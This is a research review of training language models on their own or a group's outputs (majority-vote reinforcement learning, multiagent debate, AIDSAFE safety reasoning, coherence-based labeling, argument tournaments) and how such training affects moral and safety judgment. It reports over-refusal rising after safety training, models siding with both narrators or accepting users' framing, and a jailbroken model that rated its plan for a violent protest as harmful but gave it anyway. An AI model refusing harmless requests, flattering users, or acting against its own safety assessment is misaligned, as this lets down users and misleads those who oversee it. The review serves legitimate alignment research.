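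Some safety results suggest that students learn more than a style of writing. After training on a small dataset, a model that learned only to refuse failed against 50 percent of attacks written in a cipher. A model that Wang, Qin and colleagues trained on reasoning failed against 2.5 percent, even though the attacks looked very different from its training requests.

A model can also write a sound assessment and then give an answer that contradicts it. The researchers taught one version to score its own reasoning for safety. When a jailbreak prompt asked it to help plan a violent protest, it called its draft "extremely harmful and irresponsible", gave it a safety score of 0.0, and produced a plan anyway. After the researchers added a final step that explicitly bases the answer on the lowest score, the success rate of that family of jailbreaks fell from 11 to 4.5 percent, so the student had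 to learn separately to base its answer on its assessment. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise found that their students' unsafe answers usually still contained reasoning.

The moral examples raise more doubt. In one from Chakraborty and colleagues, the 3B model reasons about whether to put an injured deer out of its misery. Before training, it argued that benevolence, security and social norms all favor euthanasia, but after training it argued that the same values all favor keeping the deer alive. Both discussions of benevolence began with the same sentence about kindness to the animal. The new verdict matched the label, "oppose", but the label concerned only whether respect for life counts against killing the deer, and the model treated it as a conclusion about what to do.

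Before training, the model misstated a trolley example, writing that pulling the lever would save only one person. The trained versions repeated the mistake, then listed seven values and wrote that all of them supported pulling it. A person really weighing the case would probably notice the contradiction in the facts and expect at least one value to count against killing someone.

These are selected examples, and the student may reason better elsewhere. To test whether the content of the teacher's reasoning explains the improvement, the researchers could train two more students, one on the teacher's verdicts alone and the other on correct verdicts paired with reasoning from different cases. They could then compare all three students on MoralCoT, a set of 148 short cases that they used to compare prompts but not for distillation. If the student trained on mismatched reasoning did as well as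 the original, the content of the reasoning would not explain the improvement.

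## Training one model on a vote or a group discussion

A developer without a larger model to copy can instead train a model on a group's answer. The group can be repeated samples from one model or several models in discussion.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, tested the simplest version, which they call test-time reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
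2. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
3. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training on 32 of the answers makes the rewarded ones more likely.
4. The updated model votes again, which produces a new label.

The researchers trained on the test questions, but without the correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer for two of their models.

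| Task | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC (competition math) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

On MATH-500, a single answer from the trained Qwen model was right more often than a vote of 64 samples had been before training (66.4 percent). This is possible because the labels improve as the model improves.

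Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer within the token limit. A smaller Qwen model started at 25.9 percent on the easiest MATH-500 problems, lower than its score on much harder ones. Its responses averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2 percent and averaged 624 tokens.

Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm in mathematics. At the start of training on AIME, only 37 percent of the Qwen model's majority labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Even when the label was wrong, most of the model's wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned 0, because they were spread over many numbers.

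This luck disappears when a question has only two possible verdicts. If seven of ten samples tell the sister to write "no" when she shouldn't, all ten samples get the wrong reward. The small changes on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, fit this explanation, though the models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge.

### How a wrong answer locks in

TTRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation. If a share v of the answers match the majority, the adjusted rewards are

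+√((1 − v)/v) for an answer that matches, and −√(v/(1 − v)) for one that doesn't

At 70 percent agreement, each majority answer gets +0.65 and each dissenting answer gets −1.53. At 95 percent, the values are +0.23 and −4.36. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty for each dissenting answer grows without limit as agreement approaches 100 percent, even if the majority is wrong.

Which answer wins can depend on chance. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied questions with two close leading answers. In their simplest model, the probability that the initial runner-up wins is approximately

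Φ(−g / (σ√η))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the noise in the votes. A larger step gives a few early samples more influence, so the runner-up wins more often. In one simulated question it won 30 percent of the time. In a real network, training on the less common answers also shifts the two leaders, which can favor one of them.

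The researchers then trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as settled once one answer reached 95 percent probability. In the runs they continued, the models didn't later change their answer to any of the 1,792 settled questions. A model that at first advises the sister to lie 52 percent of the time could therefore become nearly certain of either answer, and further training of this kind probably wouldn't undo that.

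A developer may be able to intervene before that happens. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early period in which only a minority of the model's answers are right. The majority label flips often during this period, then stops flipping before accuracy visibly falls. A developer can track the flips without an answer key, but they only indicate that a label is about to settle. A developer could also check the majority answer with outside tools, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but a tool like a calculator can't determine whether the brother's privacy outweighs the landlord's interests.

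### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Training on many questions at once can protect a model from its own wrong labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch, because they all update the same weights. If the wrong labels change the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel.

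To test this, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels for math answers and measured how closely training still pushed the weights in the right direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random left the figure at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones cut it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31 percent, training pushed the weights slightly in the wrong direction.

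In mathematics, the majority's mistakes behaved like random errors. Training on majority answers corrected the majority on 13 of 66 hard problems outside the training set, but it mostly made single answers more like the vote. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points, while the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent. Training on the correct answers instead raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5 percent.

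Moral errors seem less likely to cancel out. A model that favors the user's relatives over strangers will make the same mistake in cases about landlords, employers and neighbors, and training on those wrong labels will strengthen the bias. Wilson and colleagues expect training on majority answers to fail when errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions, though they tested only mathematics.

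Shared influences can also make training fail entirely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that when models are trained with rewards for their own agreement or confidence, performance first rises and then falls. The timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on the choice of method, and small training sets avoided the decline. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a change shared by many questions, which grows until it overrides their separate answers. Removing this shared change prevented the collapse. Larger training sets and less certain starting models made the collapse worse, so training this way on a large set of moral dilemmas the model is unsure about would be risky.

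### Training a group on its own discussions

The training label can come from a discussion instead of a plain vote. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses three copies of a model as generators and three as critics. The generators answer a question separately. The critics then read a summary of the other answers and write new answers, and the majority answer at the end becomes the label.

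Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the label. Each critic trains on its own responses from discussions where its final answer matched the label. This data mixes cases where the critic started with a different answer and cases where it started with the label, so it practices both changing an answer and keeping it. The trained copies then discuss new questions to produce data for another round of training.

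The headline scores for this method come from a group that still has to discuss every question. The fourth column of the table shows how accurately one model, answering alone, solves competition mathematics problems after one round of training.

| Base model | Untrained, alone | Untrained, discussing | One trained model, alone | Trained group, discussing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 48.9% | 60.6% |
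| Phi-3 4B | 45.6% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

Discussion improved Phi-3's score by 7.8 points, and a single Phi-3 model improved by 4.6 points after training. Each of the other three models retained less than half of its gain from discussion. With 500 test problems, the standard errors are about 2 points, so none of these single-model gains is clearly distinguishable from chance. Distillation worked better for Mistral on grade-school problems, where the model's score when answering alone rose from 35.6 to 51.2 percent, almost matching the untrained group's 52.6 percent.

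The separate training sets mattered more over several rounds. After five rounds, the Phi-3 group had improved from 58.8 to 66.0 percent and the Mistral group from 22.5 to 28.2 percent. When the researchers trained a single model on the pooled answers, it stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Its responses had narrowed, so copies of it gave each other little new information. Models trained on their own answers kept different ways of solving problems, and their responses became increasingly unlike each other's.

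This preserves variety in the reasoning but not in the conclusions, because every training example must end with the majority answer. If the majority favors the lie on a moral question, the group might learn several ways to argue for it, while the case for honesty disappears from all six training sets.

### Rewarding one model for the group's answer

*Debate, Train, Evolve* has a single model as its final product. To discourage copying, its discussion prompt requires each model to look for its own errors, criticize two other solutions, and add a new step of reasoning if it changes its answer. On one set of math problems, this cut the rate at which models adopted a wrong answer without new reasoning from 28 to 13 percent. The student's reward is

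r = 2 · [answer matches the group's] + 0.5 · [correct format] + 0.5 · e^(−length/120)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and length is in tokens. The table averages the results for six Qwen and Llama models after one round.

| Task | One model | Three models discussing | Trained student, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| GSM-Plus (harder variations) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
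| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

On average, these students matched or slightly beat the discussion, unlike the single models in *Multiagent Finetuning*. The training method may be one reason. On GSM-Plus, rewarding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for giving the group's answer raised its accuracy from 61.8 to 69.5 percent, while fine-tuning the model on answers from the discussions lowered its accuracy to 58.3 percent. A second round raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and often lowered it, especially in the smallest model.

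The student is rewarded for matching the group's answer, regardless of the group's arguments. Discussion can therefore help only if it produces better answers than a plain vote, and earlier experiments found that it often doesn't. The study compares the student with the original model and with the discussion, but not with a student rewarded for matching a vote, so the benefit of discussing first is unknown.

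All of these tasks have checkable answers. The researchers withheld those answers during training but used them to measure the result, so they could tell that the second round did harm.

### Discussing safety policies before writing the data

Researchers at Amazon used discussion to write reasoning about safety. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, call their method AIDSAFE. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, plays every role:

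1. One copy lists what the user might want, including both harmless and harmful intentions.
2. Another reads five safety policies and this list, then drafts its reasoning and an answer.
3. Two copies take turns correcting or adding to the draft, for up to three rounds or until one agrees with the other.
4. A refiner reads the whole exchange, removes repetitive, deceptive or policy-breaking thoughts, and writes the final reasoning and answer.

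For the sister's question, the first step might treat protecting her brother and deceiving the landlord as separate considerations. The refiner would be riskier because it is also instructed to drop minor thoughts that add little, and whether the landlord's reliance on the form is minor is part of the moral question.

The researchers ran this process on 5,000 mostly harmful prompts, and Claude 3 Sonnet graded the results from 1 to 5. The reasoning scored 4.27 for fidelity to the policies, compared with 3.85 for reasoning that Mixtral wrote in one attempt. The fidelity of the answers, which are the part a user would read, rose only from 4.85 to 4.91.

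About half of the improvement in reasoning came before the discussion, probably from listing the user's intentions. The score was 4.07 after the second step, rose to 4.31 during the discussion, and fell to 4.27 after refinement, although the refiner also shortened the reasoning from about 900 tokens to 600. One copy revising its own draft three times might have produced the rest of the improvement without any discussion.

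Kumarage and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on this data and a similar amount of ordinary instruction data. For comparison, they trained the same models on existing safe answers without reasoning. The table shows the share of safe responses to two sets of harmful prompts and to jailbreaks, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answered, and accuracy on knowledge questions.

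| Model and training | BeaverTails | WildChat | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 76.0% | 31.0% | 51.1% | 98.8% | 35.4% |
| Mistral, answers only | 79.6% | 33.5% | 67.0% | 87.6% | 31.4% |
| Mistral, AIDSAFE | 96.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 94.1% | 95.5% | 72.8% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5, answers only | 88.0% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 98.0% | 55.7% |
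| Qwen2.5, AIDSAFE | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 60.5% |

AIDSAFE made both models much harder to jailbreak. It also increased over-refusal, from 1.2 to 8.2 percent for Mistral and from 0.8 to 6.4 percent for Qwen. Qwen's score on the knowledge questions fell by 15 points. One possible cause of the over-refusal is the policy on helpfulness, which, as printed in the paper, repeats the policy on hateful content word for word. If the models received that version, the policies included no instruction to be helpful.

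Models trained on reasoning that Mixtral wrote in one attempt are a better baseline for measuring the effect of discussion than the answers-only models, whose training data also lacked reasoning and came from a different source. The one-attempt models were about as safe as the AIDSAFE models but refused harmless requests significantly more often. Discussion was therefore unnecessary for most of the safety gain. Something in the AIDSAFE process reduced over-refusal, but it could have been the list of intentions or the refiner rather than the discussion, because no model was trained on data from the same process with only the discussion removed.

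### Open moral dilemmas

A search of recent preprints found no study that trained a model on group discussions of open moral dilemmas, though one may exist. The closest study that did train a model is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a judge compares competing moral arguments written by a single model. In *Narration-of-Thought*, three models represent the people affected by a dilemma, debate it, and vote on a moderator's compromise. They reached full consensus on 95 percent of one set of cases, but the paper did not train a model on the results.

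Without such a study, nobody knows whether a student model would learn the group's better arguments or only its shift toward accepting personal harm. The reward in *Debate, Train, Evolve* would favor the second outcome. It gives 2 points for matching the group's verdict and at most 1 for everything else, including keeping the answer short. If the group had agreed that the sister may write "no", a student that considered the landlord and advised honesty would score lower than one that repeated the group's verdict in one sentence.

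## Training a model on verdicts it finds coherent or well argued

A developer can also get a training signal from one model without counting its answers to each question. One way is to label many cases together and keep the set of labels that fits together best. In tests on moral questions, this brought models much closer to people's judgments. Another way is to have the model argue each case and reward the arguments it finds stronger. When researchers tried this on moral questions, the model's verdicts became firmer but didn't improve.

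### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced the first method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They mostly used it on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants. The developer turns a task into claims that the model can label true or false. A set of labels D gets the score

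U(D) = α · Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − I(D)

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, I(D) is a penalty for contradictions, and α is a weight that starts at 50. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model could have guessed each label from the others.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, slightly reworded here:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
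2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Rigging a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than rigging a program's tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are hypothetical. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each direction.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α · sum | Penalty | Score |
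|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second set is as free of contradictions as the first. It scores lower only because the model has learned from text that mostly treats lying as worse than honesty. The last set has the best score despite its contradictions, since a model that sees three claims marked true can easily guess that the fourth is too. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions during the search:

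1. Give a few claims, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
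5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

Suppose claim 1 starts with the random label "true", and the model then marks claim 4 true. When the search reaches claim 2, the model marks it true as well, which contradicts claim 1. The repair step compares keeping only claim 1 true with keeping only claim 2 true. Honesty fits better with writing correct code, so claim 1 becomes false and claim 2 stays true.

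Coherent labels aren't necessarily right, as the second row shows. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, worked out when they should be. They define coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. If a developer has N correct labels and picks the answers that best combine matching them with being coherent, then with probability 1 − δ

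accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where G is smaller when the model finds the correct answers more probable. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the pretraining text reflects the right answers. If a moral mistake is common in that text, the most coherent labels may well include it. The bound also says nothing when N is zero, as in ICM, and for that case Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture.

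ICM's score also differs from joint probability in a way that can favor beliefs that support only each other. Suppose two questions each have three possible answers, A, B and C. The model gives the pair (A, A) a probability of 10 percent and never uses A otherwise, so one A makes the other certain. It gives (B, B) a probability of 40 percent, but pairs B with C so often that one B predicts the other only two times in three. Mutual predictability ranks (A, A) first, although the model gives (B, B) four times the probability. Qiu and colleagues connect this to a dispute about reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Some philosophers worry that beliefs are circular if they all justify one another.

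### Testing coherent labels on moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They used two main collections of human judgments, Norm Bank and ETHICS. Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." ETHICS has more than 130,000 short scenarios, and they used its sections on everyday morality, duties, justice and utilitarianism.

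On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank statements, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81 percent of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models did worse, even with many human-labeled examples in their prompts. On everyday morality in ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67 to 96 percent for Mistral. On duties and justice, the smaller Llama's accuracy rose from about 58 to 80 percent.

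The gains were smallest on utilitarianism, where the smaller Llama rose from 52 to 60 percent. For these questions, the model only has to say which of two experiences is more pleasant, such as a game of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle or one that tired him out enough to nap. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the questions require little weighing. People's answers to them may be harder to predict from text.

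The researchers then fine-tuned each base model on its own ICM labels, which improved accuracy slightly further. On Norm Bank, three of the four models slightly outperformed models fine-tuned on human labels. On ETHICS, the two kinds of labels produced matching results for most tasks. But the paper describes the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, so the models being compared differ in their starting point as well as their labels. Wen and colleagues have a cleaner comparison on a related task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Llama models trained on ICM labels were right 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for those trained on one crowdsourced human label per example.

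A preprint by Alizadeh and colleagues includes a further experiment that the published version leaves out. They used ICM to label 4,000 of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a reward model on them, and had it label the rest. The final reward model agreed with held-out human judgments 71 to 75 percent of the time, less often than ICM's labels did. An assistant trained with it won 71.7 percent of comparisons against one trained with a human-supervised reward model. This win rate is hard to interpret because the description of the experiment doesn't specify who or what judged the comparisons.

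Much of the gain in the main experiment may come from the model learning what the questions ask for. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in a base model's prompt. On tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness, this alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between no examples and many correctly labeled ones. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test random labels, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from moral knowledge that ICM found and how much came from showing the model some examples.

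ICM may also be unreliable. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that models trained on correct labels scored about 10 points higher when the training set grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, while the simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or got worse. They did not test ICM at that size.

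### What the human labels measure

Accuracy in the moral test means agreement with a particular group of people. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of what is right. English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom wrote the short ETHICS scenarios. ETHICS also excludes ambiguous items, for example by keeping only those on which four of five people agreed. The sister's question about the landlord's form might have been excluded, and the result doesn't show how ICM would label cases on which people disagree.

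The two collections aren't independent either, because Norm Bank includes the everyday-morality part of ETHICS. Both were public before the developers trained these base models, so the models may have seen some of the questions with their answers. Some of the longer ETHICS cases also come from the Reddit forum about blame, where commenters post their verdicts below each story.

The smaller Llama's accuracy on Norm Bank was only slightly above chance before ICM, which is evidence against simple memorization. But a model might recall an answer only after examples show it what kind of answer the question calls for. A better test would use scenarios that people wrote and judged after the model's training cutoff.

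Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 social groups, using 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models gave the wrong answer 12.0 percent of the time and chat models 9.9 percent, while ICM cut the rate to 4.1 percent. This test favors ICM because the correct answer for a given right is the same for every group, so the labels that best predict one another are likely to be correct too. Some of the original errors may also have come from reading the statements as factual claims, since a group can have a right on paper but not in practice. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said that a group "should have" the right.

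### A tournament of arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 2026 study by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. The researchers further trained a small Gemma-4 model that was already trained as an assistant. They took their dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*.

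A larger Gemma model extracted each dilemma and wrote its facts and two competing duties as logical statements. A solver then checked that a person could fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The sister's case would fail this check if she could decline to be a referee, because she could then avoid both writing something false and revealing the arrears.

The model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, which made 780 prompts. Each prompt led to a tournament:

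1. The model writes eight answers.
2. The same model compares every pair of answers, 28 in all, in both orders. It considers logic, persuasiveness and whether the argument helps settle the issue, then picks the better argument overall.
3. If it picks the same answer in both orders, that answer wins. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A statistical model turns the wins and ties into a strength s for each answer.
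5. Training makes an answer more likely if its strength, minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers, is above the average of the other seven.

The probability that answer i beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / [e^(sᵢ) + ν · e^(sⱼ)]

where ν is greater than 1, which leaves some probability for ties. If ν is 1.5, two equally strong answers each win 40 percent of the time and tie 20 percent of the time.

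Ties were common because the small model judges inconsistently. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. It reached no decision on a third of them, mostly because its choice changed with the order of the two arguments. When it did decide, it agreed with people 78.5 percent of the time. That makes it a reasonably good judge of argument quality, but the reward does not depend on whether an answer reaches the right verdict.

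### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

The researchers tested the trained model on three existing benchmarks. MoralChoice presents two options in a moral scenario, and reversing them shows whether their order affects the verdict. ELEPHANT has 1,391 everyday requests for advice, each also retold from the other person's side. It measures how often a model sides with the narrator in both versions and how often the model accepts the user's framing of the problem. In MORABLES, the model chooses which of five morals fits a fable.

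They also gave the untrained model four examples in its prompt, either random ones or ones chosen to discourage the fault being measured.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, chosen examples | Untrained, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with order (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Sides with both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
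| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training made the model's verdicts much less dependent on the order of the options and its advice much more direct. But the model sided with both parties to a dispute about as often as before. This is the most convincing sign that its judgment didn't improve, because the measure doesn't need another model to grade the answers, and anyone who sides with both parties must be wrong about at least one of them. It is also a failure of consistency, since the model's verdicts still depended on who told the story.

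The evidence on framing is weaker. The model graded its own answers for this measure. When a larger Gemma model graded the same answers, it marked far more of them as accepting the user's framing, 54.3 percent before training and 58.6 percent after. The two graders agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than chance, so only the direction of the change is informative. The drop on fables was larger than chance would explain, but matching a story to its moral tests reading comprehension as much as moral judgment.

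Adding even random examples to the prompt made verdicts more stable, reducing order effects more than training did. Chosen examples reduced them further and also made the model side with both narrators less often. But both kinds of example made the model accept the user's framing much more often. With the chosen examples, it also declared 32 of 587 clear-cut MoralChoice cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them. A developer who measured only order effects would have picked a prompt that made other problems worse.

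Training also changed how the model writes. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. The reward favored "must" and "should" more strongly than any other feature the researchers measured. The style changed similarly whichever ethical framework the model had to argue from, so training had not led it to adopt a particular moral theory.

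The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will take the easiest premise available, the one in the user's message. If the sister writes that the landlord's question is none of his business, such a model might start from that claim and argue firmly for "no".

### Variations and limits

Two further training runs each changed one feature of the original. In the original run, training adjusted only the visible answer, and the model's private thinking shrank from 392 to 265 words while its answers grew from 780 to 1,078. The first variation trained the thinking as well, which recovered about 2 of the 3 points lost on fables, but the model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than after the original run. The second variation replaced the novels with dilemmas invented by a model. Both variations kept the improvement in order effects, and the resulting models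 sided with the two narrators about 4 points more often than the model from the original run. Using novels therefore explains little of the result.

The researchers trained one small model, once for each version, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs. No person rated the trained model's arguments. The researchers also never trained against a separate judge, so it's unclear whether the problem comes from rewarding argument quality or from letting a model grade itself. The moral question is often which of two conflicting duties matters more, and the solver can only confirm that they conflict.

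The shared judge could become a bigger problem over repeated rounds. After training, the model failed to settle 47 percent of the human-rated argument pairs, up from about a third. Its comparisons of arguments had become less consistent even though its moral verdicts had become more so, and the next round would therefore start with a noisier reward.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies started with models at different stages of training. A base model may have learned that most people disapprove of feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat, yet answer badly because it doesn't identify the purpose of the question. ICM can fix that quickly. The Gemma model had already learned to answer such questions, so the tournament had no similar problem to fix.

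The training signals also differ. ICM links cases, so a label that excuses lying to a landlord has to be consistent with labels about lying to employers and neighbors. The tournament only compares answers to the same dilemma under the same ethical framework, so an argument can win even if it is inconsistent with the model's answers to other dilemmas. A skilled argument also gets the same reward whether its verdict is right or wrong.

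Neither study used the other's measures. Most of the ICM questions are short statements with no narrator trying to persuade the model, while ELEPHANT tests how models respond to such narrators. ICM-trained models might have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that use no labels, including a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about contested political values as about arithmetic.

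These failures all occur because a method that looks for the most predictable pattern can find who agrees with whom, or which political side a statement favors, instead of what is true. In a set of advice posts, the most predictable pattern might be that the narrator is usually right, and labels based on it would predict one another very well.

ICM's rule against contradictions could help here. A developer could include both sides' accounts of each dispute and forbid labels that clear both narrators when only one of them can be in the right. This would rule out labels that always side with the narrator, though the labels could still favor the wrong person. Testing the resulting model on ELEPHANT, and the DeepMind model on Norm Bank, would show how much of the difference between the studies comes from the methods and how much from the measures.

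## Whether the trained model can exceed its generator

A student that copies majority answers perfectly has nothing to gain from a second vote. Let a* be the answer that M0 gives most often to some question. With enough samples the vote returns a*, so every training example for that question ends in a*, and the perfect student has

M1(a*) = 1

Any vote over M1's samples is then unanimous for a*, so A(M1) = M1, and the gain from amplification is zero from the second round on. The first round can raise or lower accuracy, as the two hypothetical sets of 100 questions showed, and later rounds do not change it.

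Real training approaches this point gradually. Suppose a model gives the majority answer with probability p, and training rewards that answer while penalizing departures from the old model with weight β. He and colleagues show that training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, a model that tells the sister to write "no" 60 percent of the time would do so 80 percent of the time after one such round, 92 percent after two and 97 percent after three. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. For only 3 problems, training changed whether the model's answer was right. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already favored.

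The derivation assumes that each question is separate and that the vote is the only way to choose between answers. A student can keep improving only if one of those assumptions fails.

### Whether models judge better than they generate

A model might recognize good advice more reliably than it writes it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit of this the generation-verification gap. The model writes many answers, scores each one, and keeps the answers with high scores. The kept answers have the distribution

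M0*(y | x) ∝ M0(y | x) · w(score of y)

where w is 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. If J is the average quality of the answers by an outside standard, the gap is J(M0*) − J(M0), and a student trained on the kept answers satisfies

J(M1) − J(M0) ≥ gap − ε

where ε is the loss from imperfect copying.

Suppose 60 percent of M0's advice is good, and M0 as a judge keeps 80 percent of the good advice and 50 percent of the bad. Good advice then makes up 71 percent of what it keeps, a gap of 11 points over the original 60. If the judge is biased and instead keeps 50 percent of the good advice and 80 percent of the bad, good advice makes up only 48 percent, and the gap is negative. The method also needs varied answers, because if the student always gives the majority answer, its judge has nothing to choose between.

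Song and colleagues measured how much base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families gain from grading their own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing, while larger models closed more of the distance to a perfect score. On trivia, the gain was below 1 point for every Qwen2 model tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize the correct answer either. Small sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, and grading raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent, but the smaller Qwen2 models didn't benefit.

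When the researchers repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The models were right more often on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one right answer across many attempts. They had probably stopped producing correct answers that were too rare for the judge to preserve.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how such training can help without adding information. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that a model's outputs can't contain information about the right answers that the model itself lacks. But the model may have knowledge that its ordinary answers don't reflect. The authors define sharpening as training the model to give the response it scores highest:

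M1(x) ≈ the y that maximizes r(y | x)

In the simplest version, r is the logarithm of the probability that M0 gives to the whole response. Because M0 writes one word at a time, it can easily miss its most probable response. On a range of tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing the most probable word at each step, and fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved some of the benefit. Sharpening is complete once the student reliably gives the response M0 scores highest, whether or not that response is right.

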